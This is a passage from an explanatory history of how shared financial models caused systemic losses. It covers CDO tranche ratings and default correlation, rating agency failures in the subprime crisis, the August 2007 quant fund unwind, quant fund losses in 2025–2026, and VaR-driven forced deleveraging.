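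The next table shows how the ratings change if the bonds' true default probability is higher than 5%.

| True default probability | Senior tranche, original pool | Mezzanine tranche, second pool | Senior tranche, second pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | AAA | BBB− | AAA |
| 10% | A range | Below the rating scale | AAA |
| 12.5% | BBB range | Below the rating scale | B range (junk) |

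At 10%, the original senior tranche loses only 0.01% of its expected value, though its rating drops. The original mezzanine tranches lose about 8%. In the second pool, an average loss of about 8% uses up the first 6% and reaches the mezzanine tranche, which covers losses between 6% and 12%. That tranche loses half its expected value.

Pooling protects investors from bad luck in one pool, but not from a wrong assumption about all 40. Errors in the assumed correlation do similar damage. If the correlation within each pool is 0.40 rather than 0.20, the second pool's mezzanine tranche falls from AAA to the B range.

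These numbers are illustrative and do not come from real mortgages. The simulation also assumed, optimistically, that defaults in different pools were unrelated, though a national fall in house prices would hit them all. Coval and colleagues add that even a correctly rated senior tranche differs from an ordinary bond with the same rating, because it fails mainly when the whole economy is doing badly. The same is true in the one-factor model, where a large pool's losses exceed 15% only when M is low. Investors should have demanded more interest for that risk, but a rating measures how likely a loss is, not the economic conditions in which it would occur.

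### What the credit markets shared

The hedge funds that lost money in May 2005 held the same position, partly because they used the same model to calculate the hedge ratio. Margin calls then forced some of them to close it at the same time. A better model would have shown that trouble at two companies could hurt the equity tranche without producing much gain on the hedge, but not how many other funds had made the same bet. More varied models would therefore probably have reduced the losses without preventing them.

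Banks shared a model for pricing CDOs, the Gaussian copula, even though they had little faith in it. Their accountants, risk controllers and bonus systems all penalized desks that used a different one. These penalties constrained how banks valued trades rather than when they sold, and would have discouraged variety however many good alternatives the quants invented.

A wider choice of formulas might not have helped much. Any copula needs a default rate and a correlation, and firms that take these from the same few good years will make the same mistake. Many buyers and managers of mortgage CDOs had no estimate of their own. In February 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it had used. He got only a blank stare; the firm had relied on the rating agencies.

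## Rating agency models in the subprime crisis

Managers of mortgage CDOs could leave the analysis to the rating agencies because much of the financial system already did. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch rated nearly all the mortgage securities that banks sold to investors before the 2007–2008 crisis, so a handful of models at these three firms largely determined which securities thousands of banks, insurers and funds could hold.

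### Ratings as rules

Regulators gave ratings this power gradually. In 1975 the SEC began using the ratings of a few approved agencies to set capital requirements for securities firms. Later it limited money market funds, which many people treat like savings accounts, mostly to short-term debt in the top two rating categories. Many pension funds and insurers also had rules against buying anything below investment grade.

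Bank capital rules also relied on ratings. Under an American rule from 2001, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA tranches backed by such loans. For BB tranches, which are just below investment grade, it needed $16. A bank could therefore reduce its capital requirement by swapping its mortgages for AAA tranches backed by similar mortgages. But if an agency cut a security from AAA to BB, the requirement rose tenfold for every bank that held it, whatever the bank thought the security was worth.

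Investors also relied on ratings because they were convenient. A CDO might hold claims on 100 mortgage securities, each backed by several thousand loans, and few investors wanted to study hundreds of thousands of borrowers. The issuer paid for the rating, so it cost investors nothing.

### Rating a pool of subprime mortgages

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower with a poor credit record. Banks bought these loans from lenders, pooled several thousand at a time into a residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS) and sold it in tranches. Most subprime loans ended up in such securities, and most of the securities had investment-grade ratings, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a 2010 staff report for Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

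The issuer sent the agency a file describing every loan, including the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value. Analysts estimated how much the pool would lose under various economic conditions. From these estimates they worked out how large a cushion each tranche needed below it to earn a given rating. Interest left over after paying investors added to the cushion. A committee of analysts then reviewed the result and could change it.

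The Commission's 2011 final report describes a model that Moody's introduced in 2003 for safer mortgages. The model simulated each loan in 1,250 scenarios for interest rates, unemployment and house prices. House prices rose by about 4% a year on average across the scenarios, and Moody's did not give more weight to a fall in prices as the boom went on. Its staff told the Commission they knew the worst scenarios were too mild, so they adjusted the results to be more cautious. Moody's had no model designed for the combined risks of subprime loans until late 2006, after it had already rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities.

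### Rating a CDO made of mortgage securities

The BBB tranches of mortgage pools were harder to sell than the AAA ones, so banks packaged them into CDOs. To rate a CDO, an agency took each security's default probability from its existing rating, without reanalyzing the underlying loans. Any error in the mortgage model therefore carried over into the CDO model.

As with corporate debt, the correlations between defaults were largely guesswork. In 2005, Moody's estimated new correlations from rating changes over the previous 20 years, when house prices had mostly risen and downgrades had been rare.

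A method that Moody's introduced in 1996 shows how much depended on this guess. Analysts replaced the real pool with a smaller number, D, of imaginary bonds that defaulted independently. They called D the diversity score and lowered it if they thought the real securities were closely linked. If each imaginary bond defaults with probability p, the chance of exactly j defaults is

C(D, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᴰ⁻ʲ,

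where C(D, j) is the number of ways to choose j bonds out of D. Suppose p is 3% and a tranche loses money once more than 20% of the pool has defaulted. The chance of that is about 0.03% if D is 20, 0.8% if D is 5, and 3% if D is 1, which means that all the securities default together. Moody's later moved to simulation, and S&P used a relative of the Gaussian copula, but their analysts still had to decide how closely the securities were linked.

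### Designing securities to fit the model

Issuers could work out in advance how an agency would rate a new CDO. S&P gave arrangers its rating software, CDO Evaluator, for free, so they could test designs until they found the one with the largest AAA tranche.

*The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) uses S&P's reports on 531 collateralized loan obligations (CLOs) from 2000 to 2007. CLOs are CDOs made of corporate loans rather than mortgages. About 63% of the deals used one of four combinations of rated tranches. In the middle half of the deals, the AAA tranche made up 68% to 75% of the total. Most pools had an average rating of B, well into junk, yet 71% of the securities by value were rated AAA. Benmelech and Dlugosz suspect that arrangers followed a standard template to get the highest rating at the lowest cost.

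When arrangers design a CDO to fit a known rating model, the model also affects which securities they put in the pool. If two mortgage securities are both rated BBB but one pays more interest because traders consider it riskier, the CDO model treats them as equally safe, so an arranger who wants more income will choose the riskier one. Mortgage securities that went into CDOs did pay more interest when issued than comparable ones that were left out. The agencies later downgraded the securities in CDOs at least twice as severely as others with the same initial rating. A rating that was accurate for BBB securities in general could therefore be too generous for the ones arrangers picked.

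### What the data left out

The agencies' most costly mistake was about house prices. American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s, but they fell by roughly a quarter between 2006 and 2012.

Past subprime loans could not show what would happen if house prices fell nationwide, because subprime lending became a large business only in the 1990s and prices rose for most of the following decade. A borrower who lost a job could usually sell the house for more than the loan, or take out a new loan against its higher value. Either way, the records showed a loan repaid early instead of a default. Texas and California had suffered housing slumps, but at different times, which made a pool of loans from many states look well diversified.

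Analysts could still estimate the effect of a fall in house prices. In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers published estimates of the losses on a pool of subprime loans. Kristopher Gerardi and three other Federal Reserve economists reproduced these estimates in 2008. The last two columns of the table apply them to a hypothetical security. Its BBB tranche absorbs pool losses between 8% and 10%, and its AAA tranche loses money only if pool losses exceed 24%.

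| House prices | Lehman's probability | Loss on the pool | BBB tranche | AAA tranche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% | No loss | No loss |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% | No loss | No loss |
| Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 5.6% | No loss | No loss |
| Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% | Wiped out | No loss |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% | Wiped out | No loss |

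Three years of flat house prices would wipe out the BBB tranche in this and every similar pool. A CDO made only of such tranches would then lose everything, including its own AAA tranche, while the AAA tranches of the original pools would lose nothing. The BBB tranches appear unrelated while house prices are rising but fail together once prices stop rising, so a correlation estimated during the rise could not have been right afterwards.

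Lehman's analysts understood this sensitivity well. They called the last scenario a "meltdown" and gave it a 5% chance, but the actual fall was worse.

### The downgrades

Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime securities over a few days in July 2007. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, and 73% ended up as junk. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) counted 36,346 tranches of all kinds that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008. Nearly a third of them had been rated triple-A.

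According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), S&P downgraded, or warned that it might downgrade, more than 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDOs on a single day in January 2008. The subcommittee concluded that the mass downgrades helped cause the collapse of the subprime market and forced investors to sell securities that had lost their investment-grade status.

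### Honest mistake or bought ratings?

Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, presented the failure as an honest mistake. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, he told the Senate subcommittee that subprime loans made in 2006 had at first performed much like similar loans in the recessions of 2000 and 2001. He said the Aaa securities had enough protection to survive that, but economic conditions then became far worse.

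The agencies had some warning. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations pointed out that S&P published an article in September 2005, "Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?", that warned about the housing market. Internal emails showed that senior staff knew the market was deteriorating. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* reports that the subcommittee found both agencies knew of high delinquencies on risky mortgages in 2006 but kept giving investment-grade ratings to securities backed by them for another six months.

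The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed financial incentives. Its chairman, Senator Carl Levin, said in a 2010 statement that the three agencies' combined revenue had risen from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex securities. An agency that insisted on a larger cushion against losses risked losing the deal to a rival.

In July 2008 the SEC reported that a ten-month examination of the three agencies had found shortcomings in the rating process at each one. One analyst had told a colleague that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it." The examiners found that the agencies had weak safeguards against changing their models or methods to win business, but found no evidence that they had done so, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Finds Credit Rating Conflicts and Shortcomings* (2008), a post on a law blog.

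An agency can give a more generous rating than its model supports without changing the model. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the sizes of the AAA tranches of 916 CDOs with the sizes implied by one leading agency's model. The actual tranches were 12.1% larger on average. These upward adjustments were biggest where the model allowed the smallest AAA tranches, and the CDOs with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA.

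This finding complicates the usual story that people trusted the models too much, because investors in these CDOs would have been somewhat safer if the agency had followed its model more closely. The adjustments may also help explain why so many CDOs had AAA tranches of similar size, since they added the most to tranches that would otherwise have been smaller. But a 12% difference in tranche size is small compared with what happened, since the whole CDO becomes worthless in the invented example above.

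The evidence that issuers shopped around for the most lenient agency is limited. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated only by S&P were more likely to be downgraded later, a sign that their ratings had been somewhat inflated. More than 80% of tranches had ratings from at least two agencies, which made shopping harder, though an issuer could still choose the most lenient two of three.

Loans also became worse in ways that the models did not measure. Griffin and Tang mention research on lax lending, fraud and lenders' growing reliance on easily recorded information such as credit scores. The economists Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig studied that reliance and found that a model fitted to loans from the late 1990s underestimated defaults on later ones. Lenders who planned to sell a loan had little reason to check anything that would not affect its price, so borrowers with a given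 credit score became riskier than before. As with portfolio insurance, widespread use of a model made its assumptions less true.

Many people in the industry were probably sincere in their optimism about housing. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong studied how managers in mortgage securitization bought and sold their own homes. If these managers had expected a crash, they would have sold their houses or put off buying, but on the whole they did neither, and some bought second homes.

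CLOs help separate these explanations. Their issuers paid the same agencies, used similar software and chose equally uniform designs, yet the AAA tranches of CLOs issued before the crisis lost no principal. The agencies had much longer records of corporate defaults, covering several recessions. This suggests that a mistaken view of house prices caused most of the damage. The issuer-pays system probably made the damage worse by giving the agencies little reason to look for the mistake or to act quickly once delinquencies rose.

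### Small losses on most AAA mortgage securities

In 2018 the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig challenged the idea that AAA ratings on mortgage securities were worthless. They added up the losses through 2013 on private American RMBS issued up to 2008. AAA securities had lost 2.3% of their principal on average, and subprime AAA securities had lost less. A small share of all securities accounted for most of the losses. They concluded that the misrating of AAA securities was modest.

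The study's average loss of 2.3% on Aaa securities is compatible with the Commission's finding that Moody's cut 73% of its 2006 Aaa securities to junk. The Commission's figure covers one of the worst years, while the study averages over many, and a downgrade is a forecast of losses rather than a loss. The standard for Aaa is also extremely strict. On the scale Moody's used to rate these securities, the expected loss over ten years was 0.0055% for Aaa and about 3.4% for Baa3, the lowest investment grade. A 2.3% loss is small for a holder who didn't have to sell, but it is about 400 times what Aaa implied. The losses also came in the worst housing slump since the 1930s, when even an accurate rating would have looked too generous.

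Market prices implied far larger losses. In 2009 an index of AAA subprime tranches from 2007 traded below 40 cents on the dollar. The index tracked some of the riskier AAA tranches, but Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace found that no reasonable forecast of mortgage defaults could justify such prices. An investor with no debt could wait for the loans to pay off, but one that had borrowed against the securities could face margin calls long before then.

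CDOs, which the study did not cover, did far worse. Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams estimated that CDOs made of mortgage securities and similar assets permanently lost about $420 billion of the $641 billion originally issued, or 65%.

Forced selling and fear thus seem to explain much of the fall in the price of ordinary AAA mortgage securities, while bad models explain the losses on CDOs. But the AAA securities would have lost more if the Federal Reserve's interest-rate cuts had not made it easier for some borrowers to keep paying. Bad ratings also contributed to the forced sales, because lenders would have lent less against these securities if they had been rated lower from the start.

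### What the holders shared

Investors in mortgage securities shared models, positions and constraints, which this history tries to distinguish. They relied on the same few rating models. Many held similar positions, and some of the banks that arranged CDOs, including Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, kept large amounts of the top tranches. Capital rules and investment mandates also gave many holders a reason to sell when a single agency downgraded a security.

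The shared model mattered more here than in 1987 or 1998. If the rating agencies had used a CDO model that allowed for a national fall in house prices, they would have rated far less of each CDO AAA, and many of the worst securities would never have sold.

But adding more rating models might have made things worse, because the issuer chose which agencies to hire. Suppose three agencies estimate the losses on a pool, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the issuer hires the agency with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about 1.7 points too low on average. Variety would have protected investors only if they had seen all three estimates or had chosen the agency themselves.

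## The August 2007 losses at quantitative equity funds

Quantitative equity funds choose shares by computer model instead of studying companies one at a time. In the week of August 6, 2007, some of the most successful of these funds suffered record losses, although the stock market as a whole stayed calm until Thursday. The funds invested mainly in shares, not mortgages, but an investor with losses on subprime mortgages had probably begun to sell a portfolio of shares very similar to theirs.

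### How the funds picked shares

Most of the funds that lost money were market-neutral, meaning that they bought some shares and shorted an equal value of others. For example, a fund might buy $100 million of shares and short $100 million of different ones. If every share falls by 5%, the fund loses $5 million on the shares it bought and gains $5 million on those it shorted. If the shares it bought do one percentage point better than those it shorted, it makes $1 million whether the market rises or falls.

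To choose the two groups, a fund ranks hundreds or thousands of companies by features that have predicted returns in the past. One is value, a low share price compared with the company's profits or its book value (assets minus debts). Another is momentum, since shares that have beaten the market over the past year have tended to keep doing so for some months. A third is short-term reversal over days, since a share that fell more than others yesterday often recovers a little today, partly because someone in a hurry to sell pushed the price too low.

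Academic journals had published evidence for all of these patterns by the mid-1990s. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) points out that funds that search the same historical data will usually find the same patterns and make the same bets. Many funds also used risk software from the same few suppliers, which made their portfolios more alike. Newer products, such as "130/30" funds, added to the overlap. The manager of a 130/30 fund with $100 million buys $130 million of shares and shorts $30 million, often using similar rankings. Investors had about $75 billion in such funds by 2007.

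LTCM's rivals had tried to copy its trades, but quantitative funds could end up with overlapping portfolios without knowing anything about each other. When one fund closed its portfolio quickly, the others would lose money both on the shares they owned and on the ones they had shorted.

### August 1 to 10

Signs of trouble appeared in July. Portfolios of cheap shares did badly all month, and trading on the New York Stock Exchange reached record levels in the last full week. The hedge fund Sowood lost more than half its value, mostly on credit investments, and sold its portfolio to a rival.

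On Wednesday, August 1, a short burst of selling hit shares that looked cheap by two common measures. Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to place it between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. in their follow-up paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* A longer wave, strongest among the shares of financial companies, began when the market opened on Monday, August 6, and lasted until about 1:00 p.m.

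The funds lost heavily on Tuesday and Wednesday, yet the S&P 500 rose on both days, and bonds, currencies and commodities traded normally. On Thursday the S&P 500 fell by 2.95% and the funds lost money again. On Friday, August 10, most of the price moves that had hurt them reversed.

Khandani and Lo collected these losses from reports in the *Wall Street Journal*.

| Fund | Loss | Period |
|---|---|---|
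| Goldman Sachs Global Equity Opportunities | Over 30% | Week of August 6 |
| Tykhe Capital's largest fund | About 20% | August, as reported on the 10th |
| Highbridge Statistical Opportunities | 18% | August 1–8 |
| A key Renaissance Technologies fund | 8.7% | August, as reported on the 10th |
| Highbridge Statistical Market Neutral | 5.2% | August 1–8 |

Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one such day would be extremely unlikely in the lifetime of the universe. More likely, the funds had estimated volatility from unusually calm years, as LTCM had.

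Funds that kept their positions did much better than the table suggests. An index of market-neutral hedge funds lost only 0.39% over all of August.

### A strategy that buys yesterday's losers

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so in their first study they simulated a simple strategy that Lo had helped to analyze in 1990. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts the ones that did better. With N shares, the weight on share i is

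w = −(1/N) × (R − Rₘ),

where R is the share's return yesterday and Rₘ is the average return of all N shares. Suppose there are four shares, which returned +3%, +1%, 0% and −4%. The average is zero, so for every $100 the strategy puts into the fourth share, it shorts $75 of the first and $25 of the second.

The strategy makes money by supplying liquidity. It buys shares that other people are eager to sell and profits if the price recovers. If someone keeps selling the same shares for days, the shares that fell yesterday keep falling and the strategy loses money. Its losses can therefore reveal a large sale even when nobody can identify the seller.

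The strategy made an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007 when applied to almost all American shares. No fund could have earned the early figures, because they exclude the cost of trading nearly 5,000 different shares every day. But the decline is consistent with managers' observations that more funds were competing for the same profits, trading technology had improved, and the market had become less volatile. In one database, the hedge funds that bought and shorted shares managed over $160 billion by early 2007.

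A fund can make up for shrinking profits by borrowing more. Leverage here counts long and short positions together, so a fund with $4 of each for every $1 of capital has leverage of 8. The strategy's basic version has leverage of 2. To earn as much in 2007 as the basic version earned in 1998, a fund needed leverage of about 2 × 0.57 / 0.13, or almost 9. Khandani and Lo later wrote that leverage of 4 to 10 was common among these funds, although they had no data from lenders.

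| August 2007 | Return at leverage of 2 | Return at leverage of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The strategy's daily volatility in 2006 was 0.52%. Its loss from Tuesday to Thursday was 7.6 times the three-day volatility that figure implies.

The same simulation shows no sign of stress in August 1998, during the LTCM crisis. Khandani and Lo suggest that in 1998 fewer firms traded both bonds and shares, less money was in strategies of this kind, and the funds borrowed less.

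### Why cautious funds missed the rebound

The next table applies these returns to a fund that has $100 of capital and leverage of 8 on Monday night. It leaves out the effect of the fund's own trades on prices.

| What the fund did | Capital on Thursday night | Capital on Friday night |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its positions the same size | $72.6 | $96.3 |
| Sold each day to keep leverage at 8 | $74.9 | $92.6 |
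| Did the same, then halved its leverage on Thursday night | $74.9 | $83.8 |
| Did the same, then sold everything on Thursday night | $74.9 | $74.9 |

The fund that did nothing did best, but it needed patient lenders because its leverage had risen to 11 by Thursday night. It also could not have known that night that prices would recover the next day. Khandani and Lo call the decision to cut risk both prudent and disastrous, since so many funds made it at once.

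### Dating the sales

In the second study, Khandani and Lo searched about 805 million trades from July to September for signs of the sellers. They ranked the companies in the S&P 1500 index every month by five measures. Three measured value by comparing the share price with book value, profits or cash flow. The fourth was price momentum, the return over the past year excluding the latest month. The fifth was earnings momentum, the growth in quarterly profits relative to how much that growth usually varied. For each ranking, they simulated a portfolio that owned the top tenth of the shares and shorted the bottom tenth.

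If funds were closing portfolios like these, shares at the top and bottom of the rankings should have traded unusually heavily, and they did. In early August the five rankings explained over 10% of the differences in trading volume between shares, compared with at most 5% before July. On August 8 they also explained 13.9% of the differences in returns, the highest figure of the year.

The two waves of selling look different, so there may have been more than one seller. On August 1, the selling seems to have come from portfolios that owned shares that were cheap relative to book value and profits. On August 6, it seems to have come from portfolios that owned shares that were cheap relative to book value but shorted those that were cheap relative to profits.

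Khandani and Lo also tested a faster strategy that acts roughly like a market-maker. Every five minutes it bought the 10% of shares that had just fallen most and shorted the 10% that had just risen most. On August 1 it gained an average of 0.05% per five-minute period. On August 8 it lost 0.19%, and positions held for an hour lost 0.62%. It did not become profitable again until August 14.

To interpret these losses, they derived a formula for the profit from buying losers, shorting winners and holding the positions for n periods. In a simplified version, with profit measured in units of the variance of temporary price moves, it is

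(1 − θⁿ)/2 − V × ρ(1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ).

The first part is the reward for supplying liquidity. θ is the fraction of a temporary price move that remains after each period, so the reward grows as prices recover. The second part is the loss from a trend that affects many shares at once, such as one caused by a large sale. ρ measures how strongly the trend carries over from one period to the next, and V depends on the trend's size and how unevenly it affects shares.

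In an example with θ = 0.5 and V = 3.125, a trend with ρ = 0.1 causes the strategy to lose 0.06 after one period, but it has gained 0.14 by the fifth. With ρ = 0.2, it loses at both horizons. A moderate wave of selling should therefore hurt traders who have to close their positions quickly and reward those who can wait. The daily strategy, shown here at a leverage of 2, follows this pattern.

| Positions opened | After 1 day | After 2 days | After 3 days | After 5 days |
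|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 6 | −1.5% | −1.8% | −1.8% | +3.4% |
| August 7 | −2.9% | −4.5% | +1.4% | +4.5% |
| August 8 | −4.0% | +3.8% | +7.8% | +8.2% |
| August 9 | +6.9% | +10.1% | +9.8% | +9.0% |

Trading in the ranked shares was heavy all week, but the worst losses came on August 8 and 9. Khandani and Lo infer that market-makers withdrew starting on August 8, after losing money on the two previous days. By 2007, hedge funds with fast computers did much of the market-making, and unlike the exchange's official dealers, they had no duty to keep trading.

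### Testing the unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis is that one or more investors quickly closed a large market-neutral portfolio, the price impact caused losses at similar funds, and those funds then cut their own positions.

The rebound is the best evidence that forced sales caused the losses. All five simulated portfolios were back within 2% of their August 8 opening values by the close on August 13. The lack of a rebound after the 1987 crash had led the CFTC to doubt that forced sales caused that one. The calm in the wider market in 2007 also fits this explanation, because a fund that sells one group of shares and buys another has little effect on the market average. The simulated losses were largest among mostly small and medium-sized companies, which these funds preferred because the smallest were hard to trade and the largest offered little profit.

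Both studies stress that all this evidence is indirect. The simulated portfolios are much simpler than real ones, and nobody outside the firms and their lenders could see who was trading. The evidence that market-makers withdrew is weaker than the evidence for the sale itself. If funds had sold faster after Tuesday's losses, the pattern would have been much the same, and the studies' measure of price impact did not jump until August 10.

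The first seller remains unidentified. Khandani and Lo suspect that a bank's trading desk or a hedge fund with several strategies had lost money on mortgages and sold shares because it could do so quickly, while mortgage CDOs had few buyers by then. But they acknowledge that several managers might have decided to reduce risk in a month when investors were nervous, without realizing how many others held the same shares.

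The first study proposed that firms finished valuing their July losses in the second week of August and then began to sell. The second study found signs of selling in July, which makes this explanation less likely. It also dropped an earlier claim that people in the industry already knew the cause of the losses. Even those directly involved may have seen only their own part of what happened.

### Losses since 2025

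Quantitative funds lost money more slowly in the summer of 2025 than in August 2007, with no single day of very large losses. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that they lost 4.2% between June and late July, while American shares rose by about 8%. The funds had shorted unprofitable and volatile companies, whose shares kept rising. Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025) attributes some of the losses to funds trying to leave crowded short positions.

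Individual funds' losses in July 2025 were modest by the standards of 2007. Qube's main fund lost 4.5% and Engineers Gate lost over 4%, but both were still up for the year, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025). That October, a $20 billion Renaissance fund reportedly lost about 15% in ten days, according to Hedgeweek's *Market reversals hit quant hedge funds*.

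In 2026 the losses centered on AI-related shares and spread well beyond quantitative funds. Computer-driven funds gave back a quarter of the year's gains in about two weeks, and their return for the year fell from 14.4% to 10.8%, according to Mackenzie and Cooper's July Reuters report, *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*. In October an index of market-neutral funds lost 2.48%, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 lost 0.87% (Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*). Hedge funds responded by cutting leverage at the fastest pace since March (Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*). In the week to November 20, hedge funds lost over 3%, their worst week since April 2025 (Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*).

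Goldman's figures show how broad the overlap had become. From the start of the pandemic to the end of 2025, there was no day on which stock-picking, computer-driven and multi-strategy funds all lost more than 0.8%. HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports three such days in 2026 by mid-October. It quotes Bruno Schneller as saying that much of the industry was "trading the same underlying theme, even when portfolios look very different on paper". Renaissance was among the exceptions, gaining 6% that October, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*.

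### Measuring crowding

Investors can measure crowding better than they could in 2007, when few managers knew how much money was in similar strategies. Banks such as Goldman, which lend to hedge funds and handle their trades, now publish summaries of what their clients own and how much they borrow. iTiger's *Goldman Sachs Flags Historic Underperformance for Hedge Funds in July*, a second-hand account of one such summary, says crowding had reached record highs before the losses of July 2026.

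MSCI sells a crowding score based partly on how closely the shares at the top and bottom of a ranking move together once market-wide effects are removed. If many funds trade those shares at the same time, their prices should move together. These correlations fell in the summer of 2025, and MSCI interprets the fall as a sign that funds were leaving crowded positions. That interpretation is debatable, because the rapid sales of August 2007 made the rankings explain more of the movement in prices. A slow exit might have a different effect, but MSCI could not check because it did not have the funds' holdings.

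Because the correlations cover the previous 63 trading days, they can reveal a gradual build-up but would be slow to show a three-day rush. A high score indicates a risk of large losses if funds sell together, but not when they will sell. Each bank also sees only its own clients.

### Would different models have helped?

Quantitative equity funds lost money in August 2007 because they held the same positions. Khandani and Lo illustrate this with an absurd strategy that buys every stock with an odd identification number and shorts every stock with an even one. If enough large funds adopted it and one of them closed its positions in a hurry, the others would lose money whether or not the strategy was sound.

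Unlike that strategy, the funds' real positions came from shared models. LTCM's imitators could find some of its trades by comparing two prices, but quantitative funds were unlikely to arrive at similar portfolios of several hundred shares without similar calculations. If they had ranked companies by more varied features, the first sale would have hurt fewer funds. Greater variety would probably have helped more here than in 1987 or 1998, but it would not have removed the problem entirely. In 2026, stock pickers and computer-driven funds arrived at the same crowded shares by different methods.

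Some funds sold because they had reached their lenders' limits, others because their own rules required them to cut risk after a loss, and others by choice. With less leverage, fewer would have needed to sell. But a manager who cut leverage when rivals did not would have reported lower returns than theirs in every good year, and Khandani and Lo doubt that any agreement among managers to borrow less could have lasted.

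## Value-at-risk limits and forced deleveraging since 1994

Some of the quantitative funds that sold shares in August 2007 did so because their rules required them to cut risk after a loss. Large banks began adopting similar rules in the early 1990s, usually as limits on value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability. VaR rises when markets become volatile, so these limits can make many banks sell at once, including banks that have not yet lost money.

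### From an afternoon report to a capital rule

Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of J.P. Morgan, wanted a one-page report at 4:15 every afternoon on how much the bank might lose over the next day. His staff used value-at-risk (VaR) to combine the risks of bonds, currencies and shares in one number. In October 1994 J.P. Morgan published its method and data for free under the name RiskMetrics, so other firms could calculate VaR without collecting years of prices themselves.

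RiskMetrics updates its estimate of volatility every day with the formula

new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × r²,

where r is the latest daily return and volatility is the square root of variance. Recent days therefore count most. Suppose daily volatility is 1% and the market then moves by 4% a day for five days. The RiskMetrics estimate rises to 2.2%, while an estimate that gives equal weight to the last 250 days rises only to 1.1%.

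In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, agreed to let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. The rule took effect in January 1998. Jorion (2007) explains the calculation in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*. A bank estimates the loss that it has a 1% chance of exceeding over ten trading days, and may do so by multiplying its one-day VaR by √10. Its capital charge is the higher of the previous day's figure and k times the average over the last 60 days, plus an amount for the risks of individual securities. The multiplier k is at least 3, and it can rise to 4 if the bank's losses exceed its VaR too often. With k at 3, a trading portfolio with a one-day VaR of $2.3 million needs about $22 million of capital, before the amount for individual securities.

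Banks could calculate their capital charge with a standard formula or with their own VaR models, which usually gave a lower charge. Banks that chose their own models also had to use the same VaR forecasts to manage their trading. The share of banks and securities firms in a Basel Committee survey that reported their VaR rose from 5% in 1993 to 98% by 2001.

### How a VaR limit forces sales

A fixed VaR limit permits a position inversely proportional to measured volatility, so a holder at the limit has to sell half when volatility doubles. When many holders sell to get back under their limits, prices move more, measured volatility rises again and the permitted position shrinks further. For small changes, the strength of this feedback is the loop gain described at the start of this history. If a 1% cut in positions adds 0.5% to measured volatility, the gain is 0.5, and an initial 10% rise in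 volatility grows to about 20%.

Losses force further sales, because many firms set their VaR limit in proportion to their capital. Suppose a fund has 100 of assets and 10 of capital, and keeps its VaR equal to its capital, or 10% of assets. Prices then fall by 1%, which reduces its assets to 99 and its capital to 9, and higher volatility raises VaR to 12.5% of assets. The fund can now hold only 9 / 0.125, or 72, so it has to sell 27. If it had kept its leverage at 10 instead, it would have sold only 9. The same rule encourages buying when markets are quiet. If VaR drops from 10% to 8% of assets, 10 of capital supports 125 of assets instead of 100.

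The Basel capital charge responds slowly to a jump in VaR because it is based on a 60-day average of VaR. If VaR suddenly doubles, the charge rises by less than 2% the next day and takes about three months to double. A trading desk's internal limit usually applies to the current day's VaR, so it is more likely to cause a hurried sale.

### Warnings in 2000 and 2001

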